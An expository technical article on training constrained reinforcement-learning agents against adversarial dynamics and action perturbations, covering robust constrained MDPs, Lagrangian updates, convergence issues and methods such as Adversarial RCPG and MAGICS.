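# Training constrained agents against adversarial dynamics and action perturbations

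## Why train a constrained agent against an adversary?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the joint angles and speeds of a robot, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that gives each state an action or a probability for each action, to maximize the total reward. Trial and error on a real robot is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so engineers often train the policy in a simulator and then transfer it to the robot.

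Many tasks also have a safety requirement that the reward captures poorly. A walking robot, for example, should move fast but rarely fall. Constrained reinforcement learning tracks safety with a separate signal, the cost, which counts falls, collisions or other unsafe events. The agent must maximise reward while keeping its expected cost within a set limit.

The agent learns to stay within the budget in a simulator, but no simulator matches the real system exactly. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, point to wear and tear, uncalibrated sensors and conditions that drift over time. Such effects change how a physical system responds to its controls, which can make a policy exceed its budget as well as lower its reward. One remedy is to train the agent against an adversary, a second policy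 that learns to pick the most harmful disturbances within a set limit.

### Rewards, costs and budgets

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, a reward function $r$ and transition probabilities $P$, which give the chance of each next state after each action in each state. The measure of a policy $\pi$ is its discounted return:

$$J_r(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2}r_2+\gamma^{3}r_3+\cdots\right]$$

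Here $r_t$ is the reward that the agent receives at step $t$, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in both the policy and the transitions. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which is 2. Putting a cost function $c$ in place of $r$ gives the discounted cost $J_c(\pi,P)$. A constrained MDP then asks for the best policy whose cost stays within a budget $d$:

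$$\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,P)\le d$$

A budget on the expected total cost is only one way to write a safety requirement. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, list it alongside limits on the probability of a high total cost and limits that must hold at every step. The budget is more lenient than a limit at every step, since it allows an occasional bad episode if the average stays low enough.

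The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is to fold the cost into the reward with a weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\pi,P)-\lambda\left(J_c(\pi,P)-d\right)$$

The multiplier sets how heavily cost is penalized. It rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls while the policy is under it, until the policy settles at the best trade-off the budget allows. This assumes a single fixed $P$, which in practice is the nominal model, the simulator's undisturbed dynamics.

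### A machine that must cool down

A two-state example, adapted from *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025), shows what can go wrong. A machine earns 1 for every step in which it runs and 0 for every step in which it cools. While it runs, the agent can leave it alone or choose the action "cool", which fails with probability $p$ and then leaves the machine running. If the action works, the machine cools for one step and then runs again. In the nominal model $p$ is 0.5, but the true value could lie anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The discount factor is 0.5, and the discounted number of cooling steps must be at least 0.1. This threshold is the only change from the paper, where it is 1. No policy can reach 1, because choosing "cool" at every opportunity would give only 2/3 even if the action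 never failed.

A required minimum is a cost budget with the sign reversed. If each cooling step has a cost of −1 and the budget is −0.1, a discounted cost of at most −0.1 means discounted cooling of at least 0.1. Some papers use minimums and others use budgets, but the argument is the same for both.

A policy for this machine comes down to one number $x$, the probability of choosing "cool" in a running step. The machine actually starts to cool with probability $q=x(1-p)$. Let $V$ be the discounted reward from a running state. The machine earns 1 now. With probability $1-q$ it is back in the same position one step later, and with probability $q$ it is back two steps later, after a cooling step that earns nothing:

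$$V=1+\gamma(1-q)V+\gamma^{2}qV,\qquad\text{so for }\gamma=0.5\text{:}\quad V=\frac{4}{2+q}$$

Every step is either a running step or a cooling step, so the two discounted totals add up to 2, and discounted cooling is $2-V=2q/(2+q)$. Setting this equal to 0.1 gives $q=2/19$, or about 0.105. Cooling loses reward, so the best policy cools exactly that much.

With the nominal $p$ of 0.5, half the attempts work, so the trained policy chooses "cool" with probability 0.211, which exactly meets the requirement on the simulator. If $p$ is really 0.75, only a quarter of the attempts work, and discounted cooling drops to 0.051, about half the required amount. To meet the requirement over the whole range of $p$, a policy has to choose "cool" with probability 0.421.

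| True failure probability $p$ | Nominal policy: cooling | Nominal policy: reward | Robust policy: cooling | Robust policy: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.146 | 1.854 | 0.273 | 1.727 |
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 1.900 | 0.190 | 1.810 |
| 0.75 | **0.051** | 1.949 | 0.100 | 1.900 |

The failure comes mainly from the conflict between safety and reward, not from the simplicity of the toy machine. Whenever the two conflict, a good optimiser uses up the whole safety budget, so even a small unfavourable change in the dynamics pushes the policy over it. The violation doesn't show up as lower reward either. At a $p$ of 0.75, the nominal policy earns more than it did in training because the machine is running when it should be cooling. The robust policy earns about 5% less here if the nominal model turns out to be right.

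An alternative is to vary the simulator at random, which engineers call domain randomisation. Suppose each training episode draws $p$ uniformly from the range 0.25 to 0.75, and the agent must meet the cooling requirement on average over episodes. The trained probability of choosing "cool" then rises by less than 0.001, because episodes in which cooling works well offset those in which it works badly, and the policy still fails at $p = 0.75$. Randomisation helps when the requirement concerns the average machine, but it does much less for someone who owns one machine and does not know its $p$.

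Ma and colleagues saw similar behaviour in larger problems. In one, an agent crosses a grid of 24 squares to reach a target, with a limit on how often it may hit an obstacle or the edge. Its moves always went as intended in training but could slip sideways in testing. An agent trained without regard to slipping learned the shortest path, which risks breaking the limit when moves slip. The robustly trained agent took a longer path that stayed within the limit. In a second test, a small car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, and the experimenters raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003 in the simulator's units. Both agents reached the goal under normal gravity, but the robust one incurred much less cost under the stronger gravity.

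### Worst cases and zero-sum games

The robust MDP makes the worst case explicit. It replaces the single $P$ by an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which holds all the dynamics that the designer considers possible, and ranks policies by their worst return over that set:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;J_r(\pi,P)$$

For the cooling machine, $\mathcal{P}$ contains one model for each $p$ between 0.25 and 0.75. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the formula as a game in which the agent first commits to a policy, and then an adversary, sometimes called Nature, picks the transition probabilities that hurt this policy most.

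The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. In the fuller version the adversary has a policy of its own, $\nu$, and acts at every step just as the agent does. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, give the classical result that, under suitable conditions and if both sides may randomise, such a game has a well-defined value:

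$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}J_r(\pi,\nu)=\min_{\nu}\max_{\pi}J_r(\pi,\nu)$$

So it makes no difference which side commits first, and at the solution neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. Lloyd Shapley introduced games of this type in 1953. According to Grand-Clément, Satia and Lave wrote the first paper on robust MDPs in 1973, and in it they already noted how closely robust MDPs resemble these games.

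Adding a budget gives the robust constrained MDP, in which the cost as well as the reward faces the worst dynamics in the set:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}J_r(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}J_c(\pi,P)\le d$$

The worst case for the reward need not be the worst case for the constraint. For the cooling machine, the reward is lowest when $p$ is 0.25, but the cooling is lowest when $p$ is 0.75. This mismatch can create a duality gap, a difference between the true optimum and the value that the Lagrange multiplier method finds.

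Training an adversary uses reinforcement learning to search for the worst case. If only one parameter is uncertain, a designer can find the worst case by checking both ends of its range. But a legged robot has many uncertain masses, friction coefficients and delays, and the most harmful disturbance depends on what the robot is doing at that moment, so no list of test conditions covers every case.

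### From pushing simulated robots to keeping a budget

The idea of treating modelling errors as an adversary is older than deep learning. In control theory, engineers use the H-infinity method to design a controller for the worst disturbance, with nature as the opponent in a zero-sum game. Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya applied this idea to reinforcement learning in 2005 by training a "disturber" alongside the controller. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez credit them with the term "robust reinforcement learning".

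The modern form dates from 2017, when Pinto, Davidson and colleagues observed in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong model and an outside force can have the same effect. Higher friction than expected, for example, acts like an extra force at the points of contact, opposing the motion. They conjectured that a policy able to withstand every force an adversary could find would also cope with changed friction or mass, even if neither had varied in training.

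Pinto and colleagues tested adversarial training on five simulated bodies: a pendulum on a cart, a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". Each adversary could push at chosen points, such as the hopper's foot or the cheetah's torso and feet, up to a maximum force. Agent and adversary both used neural-network policies and took turns learning, so one policy stayed fixed while the other trained. The adversary's reward was the negative of the agent's. They repeated the training 50 times per task from different random starting points.

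The learned pushes were better targeted than random ones. When the pendulum's cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so that the pole would fall unless the cart sped up further. The more obvious push, in the opposite direction, would have done less harm because the cart could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

Policies trained this way kept more of their reward than ordinary ones when the experimenters changed the body's mass or the friction of the ground, which supports the conjecture for these bodies. Pinto and colleagues also report that, with no disturbance, adversarial training gave higher rewards on all four of the harder bodies when averaged over training runs. The results for the best single policies were mixed. The adversarially trained walker scored 5,854 against 5,418 for the ordinary one, and the cheetah 5,444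 against 5,093, but the hopper and the swimmer scored slightly lower with adversarial training. These scores are all rewards, and the experiments set no limit on how often a robot could fall, so they leave open whether such training would keep an agent within a safety budget.

The budget entered three years later. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, merged the constrained and the robust MDP into the combined problem above. Their main motive was the move from simulator to real system. Domain randomisation, they argued, offers no guarantees, while a safety-critical policy needs assurance that its worst-case cost will stay within budget once it leaves the simulator. Their uncertainty set contains all transition probabilities $p$ close to the nominal ones $\bar p$, separately for each state $s$ and action $a$:

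$$\lVert p-\bar p_{s,a}\rVert_1\le\psi_{s,a}$$

The left side adds up the absolute differences over all possible next states. For the cooling machine, moving the failure probability from 0.5 to 0.75 changes two probabilities by 0.25 each, so the set needs a radius $\psi$ of 0.5. Russel and colleagues use a formula that sets the radius from data. Under this formula, about 47 recorded attempts at cooling would justify a radius of 0.5 with 95% confidence. The radius shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving it takes four times as many.

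The paper's lasting contribution is its formulation, but its evidence is thin. Russel and colleagues tested their algorithm on only one problem, ordering stock for a warehouse, and reported the returns but not whether the policies violated the constraint. The robust constrained version earned higher returns than the robust version without a constraint. Adding a constraint can only reduce the set of available policies, so this difference probably comes from how the training went, and it has no bearing on safety.

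Earlier work on constrained agents computed the worst case directly, by sorting the estimated values of all possible next states and shifting probability towards the bad ones. In *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens (2023) identified two drawbacks of this approach. The agent faces the hardest dynamics from the first episode, before it has learned anything, and one wrong value estimate can abruptly change the dynamics everywhere. Bossens replaced the calculation with a learned adversary that starts at the nominal model and gradually makes the dynamics harder, within the same kind of radius. This combined the two lines of work by training an agent with a budget against an opponent that learns.

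Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) argue for training against an adversary in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, using the example of a self-driving car merging into a busy lane. The other drivers react to the car, which random noise would not do. One may block the gap if the car merges aggressively, or speed up to close it if the car hesitates. The authors add that when the agent has a constraint budget, an adversary can concentrate on making the agent exceed it, which may take quite different disturbances from those that lower its reward. They describe their work as, to the best of their knowledge, the first on safety-constrained learning under explicit adversarial dynamics, but Bossens had trained an adversary of this kind three years earlier.

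In a robust MDP, the worst dynamics already depend on the agent's policy, so Ganguly and colleagues go too far when they argue that a fixed uncertainty set is fundamentally inadequate for opponents who react. Grand-Clément explains that if the adversary may choose separately for each state and action, and the objective is a discounted return, an adversary that remembers the whole history does no better than one that fixes its choices in advance. Reacting does matter when the set links the adversary's choices across states. For example, a robot's mass is the same in every state, so an adversary that could change it from moment to moment could lower the agent's return more than any fixed mass would.

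### Forces, physical parameters and actions

What an adversary controls determines which errors the training covers. An adversary that applies forces, as in the work of Pinto and colleagues, can push at different places and in different directions at each step, and can affect the body in ways the agent's own motors cannot. Forces are a natural model of gusts, bumps and collisions, but only an indirect model of other errors.

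An adversary can instead set physical parameters such as mass, friction, gravity or the failure rate of a valve. These are closest to what engineers are usually unsure about when they move from a simulator to the real system, and their limits are easy to interpret, such as a minimum and maximum payload weight. But the designer has to know which parameters might be wrong, and Pinto and colleagues preferred forces because they thought it infeasible to list them all. Both approaches also require access to a simulator's internals.

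The remaining option is to interfere with the agent's actions. In an action-robust MDP, which Tessler and colleagues introduced, the adversary either sometimes replaces the agent's chosen action with its own or blends its own action into every command. This requires only access to the commands between the policy and the motors, not a specified set of transition probabilities. But the adversary can only cause effects that the agent's own actuators could produce.

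These categories overlap. A heavier robot behaves much as if something were pushing against its motion, and the faulty cooling action is both a wrong parameter and a corrupted action. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey of the wider field, nevertheless treats perturbed actions separately from perturbed transitions. An adversary that falsifies the agent's observations but does not change the dynamics poses a different problem. *TCRL* (2026) applies adversarial training to constrained agents whose state observations contain errors that persist from one step to the next. For the cooling machine, that would mean a faulty thermometer, and a perfectly working valve would not protect against it.

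## How are the agent, the adversary and the Lagrange multiplier trained together?

Training a constrained agent against an adversary means adjusting three things at once: the agent's policy $\pi$, the adversary's policy $\nu$ and the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. All three share one objective, the Lagrangian, which is the discounted reward minus the weighted excess cost:

$$L(\pi,\nu,\lambda)=J_r(\pi,\nu)-\lambda\left(J_c(\pi,\nu)-d\right)$$

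The agent changes $\pi$ to raise $L$, while the adversary and the multiplier both move to lower it. As a single problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;L(\pi,\nu,\lambda)$$

If any allowed disturbance pushes the cost above $d$, a large enough $\lambda$ makes $L$ arbitrarily low, so the agent has to keep the cost within $d$ under every allowed disturbance. Once it does, the minimum is at $\lambda=0$, leaving only the worst-case reward. The formula is therefore equivalent to the robust constrained MDP. In practice, training changes $\lambda$ slowly and lets the two policies adapt to it, and this change in the order of optimization can create a duality gap.

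Some papers count everything as a cost. Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, minimise a cost in place of maximising a reward and shift the safety cost so that its budget is zero. In the notation used here, their problem is:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\nu}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;-J_r(\pi,\nu)+\lambda\left(J_c(\pi,\nu)-d\right)$$

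The expression is just $-L$, so the updates are the same in both conventions.

### One training iteration

Most algorithms repeat some version of this loop:

1. The agent and the adversary act together in the simulator for one or more episodes, and the program records the states, actions, disturbances, rewards and costs.
2. The program fits two critics to the data. A critic is a function, usually a neural network, that estimates a future total from the current state. One critic estimates the discounted reward $V_r$ and the other the discounted cost $V_c$. Together they give the Lagrangian value of a state, $V_L=V_r-\lambda V_c$.
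3. The agent's update makes actions more likely if they led to a higher Lagrangian value than expected.
4. The adversary's update does the reverse, favouring disturbances that led to a lower Lagrangian value.
5. The multiplier changes in proportion to the measured excess cost, with a learning rate $\eta_\lambda$, and never drops below zero: $\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda(\hat J_c-d)\right)$.
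6. The program enforces the disturbance bound. It can cut a force back to the maximum, or move a mass or friction coefficient to the nearest end of its range.

Algorithms differ mainly in how much they update the agent, the adversary or the multiplier before updating the others. Some update all three by one small step per iteration, while others train the adversary almost to completion before updating the agent again.

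### Adversarial RCPG

Adversarial RCPG (robust constrained policy gradient), which Bossens introduced in 2023, applies this loop to problems with a limited number of states. Its adversary is a small neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a probability for every possible next state, so it replaces the simulator's dynamics instead of adding a disturbance to them. Before training, the program fits this network to the nominal model. Then, in each of the 5,000 training episodes, the agent samples the actions and the adversary samples the next states.

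Two theorems supply the gradients. For the agent, with policy parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta L\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}\left[Q_L(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right],\qquad Q_L=Q_r-\lambda Q_c$$

Here $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the expected future reward and cost after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Because reward and cost use the same discount factor, the proof can combine them into a single reward $r-\lambda c$ and apply the standard policy gradient theorem. The remaining term $\lambda d$ is constant, so its gradient is zero.

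For the adversary, with parameters $\phi$ and episodes of $T$ steps:

$$\nabla_\phi L=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\left[V_L(s_{k+1})\,\nabla_\phi\log\nu_\phi(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k)\right]$$

To derive this, Bossens differentiates the value of a state with respect to $\phi$. Neither the agent's action probabilities nor the immediate reward depends on $\phi$, so only the average over next states contributes. The product rule splits its derivative into a direct effect, through the probability of each next state, and an indirect effect, through the value of that state. Repeating this step on the indirect effect until the episode ends gives the sum. Since the adversary descends this gradient, it shifts probability from next states with a high Lagrangian value to those with a low one. Bossens and Nitanda later proved a discounted version for episodes of unlimited length.

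In the cooling machine example, the multiplier affects whether the adversary makes cooling fail more or less often. Suppose the agent chooses "cool" with probability 0.421 and the action fails half the time. With $\lambda=2$, the Lagrangian value is 3.10 in the cooling state and 2.19 in the running state, so the adversary makes the cooling action fail more often. With $\lambda=0.5$, the values are 1.45 and 1.90, and the adversary makes the action succeed more often because cooling now loses more reward than it adds in safety.

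The disturbance bound needs more care, because cutting back a vector of probabilities is less simple than cutting back a force. Bossens gives the adversary a multiplier of its own, $\mu$, which penalises distance from the nominal probabilities $\bar p_{s,a}$ beyond the allowed radius $\psi_{s,a}$:

$$\max_{\mu\ge 0}\;\min_{\nu}\;L(\pi,\nu,\lambda)+\mu\sum_{s,a}\left(\lVert\nu(\cdot\mid s,a)-\bar p_{s,a}\rVert_1-\psi_{s,a}\right)$$

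Bossens computes the gradient of this penalty on a fresh random batch of state-action pairs each time, rather than on the pairs visited in the recorded episodes. The adversary generates those episodes, so it could otherwise reduce the average penalty by steering the agent to states where its dynamics happen to be close to nominal, while leaving large distortions elsewhere. Bossens calls this a "system hack". The update of $\mu$ still uses the visited pairs, which gives more weight to pairs that occur often. This doesn't create the same problem, because the update does not feed back into where the adversary sends the agent.

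The resulting bound is soft because a single $\mu$ serves all state-action pairs, so the adversary could still exceed the radius at individual pairs. Bossens reports that the adversary stayed within the limits in the experiments.

The learning rates start at 0.001 for both policies and 0.0001 for both multipliers, and fall below 0.5% of those values by the last episode. In one grid-navigation task, reward and excess cost changed much more smoothly with the gradual adversary than with the older direct calculation, where they swung widely. Every method trained smoothly in another task, where the uncertainty radii were smaller (0.03 to 0.085, compared with 0.25 to 0.7) and the episodes were half as long. The gradual adversary therefore seems to matter most when the uncertainty set is large.

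### Why the updates can cycle

Each player's update treats the other two as fixed. Because they also change, the players can keep adjusting to one another indefinitely. This can happen with just two players, for example when the cooling machine's failure probability is fixed at 0.75 and only the agent and the multiplier are trained. Reward and cooling always add up to 2, so the Lagrangian simplifies to $(1-\lambda)V+1.9\lambda$, where $V$ is the discounted reward. The agent cools more when $\lambda$ is above 1 and less when it is below 1. The multiplier rises when the agent's probability of choosing "cool" is below 0.421 and falls when it is above.

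The solution is a cooling probability of 0.421 with $\lambda=1$, but the updates do not converge to it. If the agent cools slightly too much, $\lambda$ falls below 1 and the agent starts to cool less. By the time cooling is back at the right level, $\lambda$ is too low, so the agent overshoots and the process repeats in the other direction. If the agent and $\lambda$ update simultaneously with a learning rate of 0.5, they circle the solution about every 56 updates, and their distance from it doubles about every 110. Unequal learning rates change the speed of this spiral, but it still moves outward.

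*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) describes the same problem in zero-sum games generally. Gradient updates with equal learning rates may cycle even in simple matrix games. Averaging the strategies from all the updates gives a good solution in those games, but the argument for averaging depends on convexity, which neural networks lack.

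Another remedy is the "optimistic" update, which anticipates the other player's next move by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one in place of the current gradient. In the example above, this turns the outward spiral into an inward one that halves the distance about every 107 updates. *ReLOAD* (2023) applies optimistic updates to constrained MDPs and proves that the final policy converges, not only the average. The proof covers the agent and the multiplier under fixed dynamics, without an adversary.

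One version of Bossens and Nitanda's algorithm uses a related technique. It trains the agent with an "augmented" multiplier, which is $\lambda$ plus the product of the learning rate and the latest excess cost. The last update normally changed $\lambda$ by this same amount, so the augmented multiplier is the value $\lambda$ will reach after the next update if the excess cost persists.

### A slower agent and a faster adversary

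The agent and the adversary can also cycle through policies without converging. Daskalakis and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Anne Condon that this can happen even in very simple stochastic games when both players repeatedly play best responses. Condon also showed that learning converges if only one player computes best responses while the other improves its policy step by step. Giving the adversary a much higher learning rate has a similar effect, because the adversary then stays close to its best response while the agent changes slowly.

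Daskalakis and colleagues proved that this works for games with finitely many states and actions. For an error of $\epsilon$, their theorem sets the slow player's learning rate in proportion to $\epsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast player's in proportion to $\epsilon^{6}$. Ignoring constants, the fast player's rate is about 30,000 times larger for an error of 0.1. The number of episodes grows only polynomially with the size of the game and with $1/\epsilon$, but such learning rates are far too small for practical use. The theorem guarantees that the slow player's policies, averaged over training, do nearly as well as possible against a best response. The agent should therefore be the slow player, because only its policy is deployed.

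For neural networks the theory is local. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, studied two players with arbitrary smooth objectives, where $\tau$ is the ratio of the fast player's learning rate to the slow player's. With equal rates, training can settle at points that are not solutions of the game, or drift away from solutions. A solution is "strict local" if small changes by the slow player make its result worse once the fast player has responded, and the fast player's objective curves downwards away from its own best response. They proved that for every strict local solution there is a finite $\tau^*$ such that training is stable there for all $\tau$ above $\tau^*$. Other resting points become unstable if $\tau$ is large enough. The theorem does not establish whether training will get near a good solution, and computing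 $\tau^*$ requires knowing the solution first.

It also does not carry over directly to three players. The Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so it has no curvature in that direction, and the strictness condition fails whenever the multiplier learns on the fast timescale. Adversarial RCPG instead has the multipliers learn ten times more slowly than the policies. But its agent and adversary learn at the same rate, so it lacks the separation between those two that the theorems require.

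### Solving for the adversary at every step

At the extreme, a fast adversary trains almost to completion before each change in the agent's policy. With the agent and the multiplier fixed, the adversary's task is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which its "actions" are next-state distributions. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) solves this problem with transition mirror ascent, which follows the gradient while penalising large changes in the transition probabilities. The gap between the value the adversary reaches and the worst-case value shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

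Bossens and Nitanda apply this method to the Lagrangian. In each round, the agent takes several update steps, the adversary trains until it is within a set tolerance of the worst case, and then the multiplier is updated. They prove that the error falls as $1/T$ after $T$ iterations if all values and gradients are exact. If the program estimates the agent's values from samples, the error falls as $1/T^{1/3}$, so halving it takes about eight times as many samples. In the exact case, adding a bonus for random behaviour makes the error fall as $e^{-T}$, but training then converges to the optimum of the modified problem.

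These results hold under several conditions:

- Costs are bounded, and every state has some chance of being the starting state.
- The uncertainty set is convex and lets the adversary choose separately in each state, which excludes a robot whose unknown mass is the same everywhere.
- For each model in the set, some policy keeps the budget with room to spare. Bossens and Nitanda take this to rule out a duality gap, but the cooling machine meets the condition and has one.

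The sample-based theorem also assumes that the adversary's updates are exact and that the uncertainty set is small. With a discount factor of 0.99, four actions and one constraint, the stated radius is about $4\times10^{-9}$, up to an unspecified constant. The proof still holds for a wider set, but one of its error terms grows in proportion to the radius. At radii like those in the navigation task (0.25 to 0.7), the theorem is of little use for estimating how long training would take.

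The practical version uses neural networks and departs from the theory. For example, it trains the agent on states that the previous policy visited and corrects only partly for the difference between that policy and the current one. A growing penalty on policy changes normally helps training settle. But when a constraint becomes active or inactive, the multiplier can abruptly change the adversary's objective. The dynamics then change suddenly, while the penalty keeps the agent from adapting much. Bossens and Nitanda therefore reset the penalty whenever any of the adversary's parameters moves by more than half its maximum distance from its nominal value.

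On a cart-and-pole task with a speed limit, this method learned quickly. After 20,000 time steps it scored 34 on a measure that subtracts a heavy penalty for constraint violations, averaged over disturbed test conditions. A robust version of PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm, scored −39. After 200,000 steps the scores were closer, at 37 and 32. On an inventory task with 400,000 steps, the method scored −838 without the adversary and −932 with it. Using the augmented multiplier brought the score with the adversary back to −838, so the choice of optimiser mattered at least as much as the adversary on this task.

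### When the adversary breaks the system

A strong adversary can also make training impossible. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed this in linear-quadratic systems, a standard model in control theory that is simple enough to analyse exactly. In one dimension, the state $s$, the agent's input $u$ and the disturbance $w$ follow:

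$$s_{t+1}=As_t+Bu_t+Cw_t,\qquad u_t=-Ks_t,\qquad w_t=-Ls_t$$

The agent learns the number $K$ to minimise the total of $Qs_t^2+R_uu_t^2-R_ww_t^2$ over time, and the adversary learns $L$ to maximise it. There is no safety budget. The last term penalises the adversary's use of force instead of setting a hard limit on it.

Their example has $A=2.7$, $B=-0.45$ and $C=-0.15$. With $K=-4.6$ and no disturbance, the state shrinks to 0.63 times its size at every step, so the controller looks safe. But an adversary with $L$ above about 2.47 makes the state grow without limit, and for this $K$ the adversary's payoff rises without bound as $L$ approaches that value. Training the adversary therefore destabilises the system, and learning breaks down because the total cost is no longer finite.

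Starting at $K=-6.6$ avoids this, and the adversary settles at a best response of $L=-2.56$ with the system still stable. But if the agent then trains for long against that fixed adversary, the agent destabilises the system. In the cost formula, the agent's cost falls as the adversary uses more force. The adversary's force grows with the state, so the agent can push its cost towards minus infinity by making the state grow. The alternating scheme that Pinto and colleagues popularised can therefore fail even with exact gradients and a reasonable start.

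Zhang and colleagues fix both problems with a double loop. In each round, the agent takes one small step and the adversary then trains to its best response. If the initial controller can withstand its worst-case adversary, every later controller can too, and the error after $N$ agent steps is at most proportional to $1/N$. If the initial controller is stable but not robust, they first reduce its H-infinity norm, which measures how strongly it lets disturbances through, to below 1. In the example, this was enough to make even simple alternating steps converge. Simultaneous steps with equal learning rates also often worked from such a start, but they have no proof for this case. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* extends the analysis of linear-quadratic systems to algorithms that learn a critic.

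The advice to make the adversary fast assumes that the agent can survive the adversary's best response. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) points out that in systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. If the adversary gets ahead of the agent, it can bias the training data and leave the final policy less robust. Starting the adversary at the nominal model, as Bossens does, lowers this risk early in training but does not guarantee that the agent keeps up later.

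### MAGICS and the role of the critic

The theorems above mostly omit the critic, but in deep reinforcement learning both policies train on its estimates, which go out of date whenever a policy changes. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) makes the critic a player in a three-level game. The critic, with parameters $\omega$, moves first, the agent responds to it, and the adversary responds to both. The adversary's learning rate is $\tau$ times the agent's, as in Fiez and Ratliff, and the critic learns the slowest.

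The critic's update takes the responses of the two policies into account. An ordinary critic reduces its prediction error $E$ as if both policies were fixed. The MAGICS critic follows the total derivative, which includes the effect of $\omega$ on the parameters $\theta$ and $\psi$ to which the agent and the adversary would adapt:

$$\frac{dE}{d\omega}=\frac{\partial E}{\partial\omega}+\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\omega}\frac{\partial E}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial\psi^*}{\partial\omega}\frac{\partial E}{\partial\psi}$$

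The derivatives of $\theta^*$ and $\psi^*$ come from solving a system of linear equations that involves second derivatives of the policies' objective. This makes an update take about 5.5 times as much computation with A2C, a simple actor-critic algorithm, and 10.5 times as much with SAC, a more data-efficient one. An approximation reduces the SAC figure to 1.8 times.

Wang and colleagues prove that training converges if it starts close enough to a strict local solution, $\tau$ is large enough, the gradients are smooth and the sampling errors average to zero. The approximation that reduces computation for SAC introduces a systematic error, which the theorem does not cover. MAGICS also has no cost budget and no Lagrange multiplier, so the proof does not extend to the full constrained problem.

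To separate the effects of the two changes, Wang and colleagues compared MAGICS with a version that keeps the unequal learning rates but uses an ordinary critic, and with a baseline in which all learning rates are equal. The agents had to swing up a pendulum and hold it there, or run as a simulated half-cheetah. These are their results against the adversary that MAGICS trained:

| Training method | Pendulum, A2C (wins) | Pendulum, SAC (wins) | Half-cheetah, A2C (reward) | Half-cheetah, SAC (reward) |
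|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 78.8% | 66.5% | 972 | 1,444 |
| Unequal learning rates only | 36.4% | 51.5% | 316 | 1,218 |
| Equal learning rates | 59.6% | 61.3% | 361 | 990 |

MAGICS did best in all four columns, but unequal learning rates alone did worse than equal ones in three of them. The half-cheetah rewards with A2C varied widely between games, so the difference between 316 and 361 means little, but equal rates also did better on the pendulum. The chosen ratio may have been below the unknown $\tau^*$, or a fast adversary may make an ordinary critic's estimates go out of date sooner. Although the convergence proofs rely mainly on a faster adversary, it is not a reliable fix for neural networks on its own.

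## Should the adversary attack the reward, the cost or both?

Pinto and colleagues trained agents that had no safety budget, so their adversary simply received the negative of the agent's reward. A constrained agent can fail by earning too little or by costing too much, and a disturbance that causes one failure may prevent the other. The designer therefore has to choose between four targets for the adversary:

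- lower the reward, $J_r(\pi,\nu)$
- raise the cost, $J_c(\pi,\nu)$
- lower the Lagrangian, $J_r-\lambda(J_c-d)$, which combines reward and cost
- lower the reward with one adversary and raise the cost with another

The algorithm of Russel and colleagues attacks either the reward or the cost, then evaluates the agent on both under the resulting dynamics. Bossens objected that this leaves part of the constrained problem unprotected, and proposed attacking the Lagrangian instead.

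### What each target guarantees

Suppose an adversary that attacks the reward always finds the dynamics that minimize it. If the agent stays within its cost budget against this adversary, we know only that it meets the budget under those dynamics. It could still exceed the budget under other dynamics in the uncertainty set.

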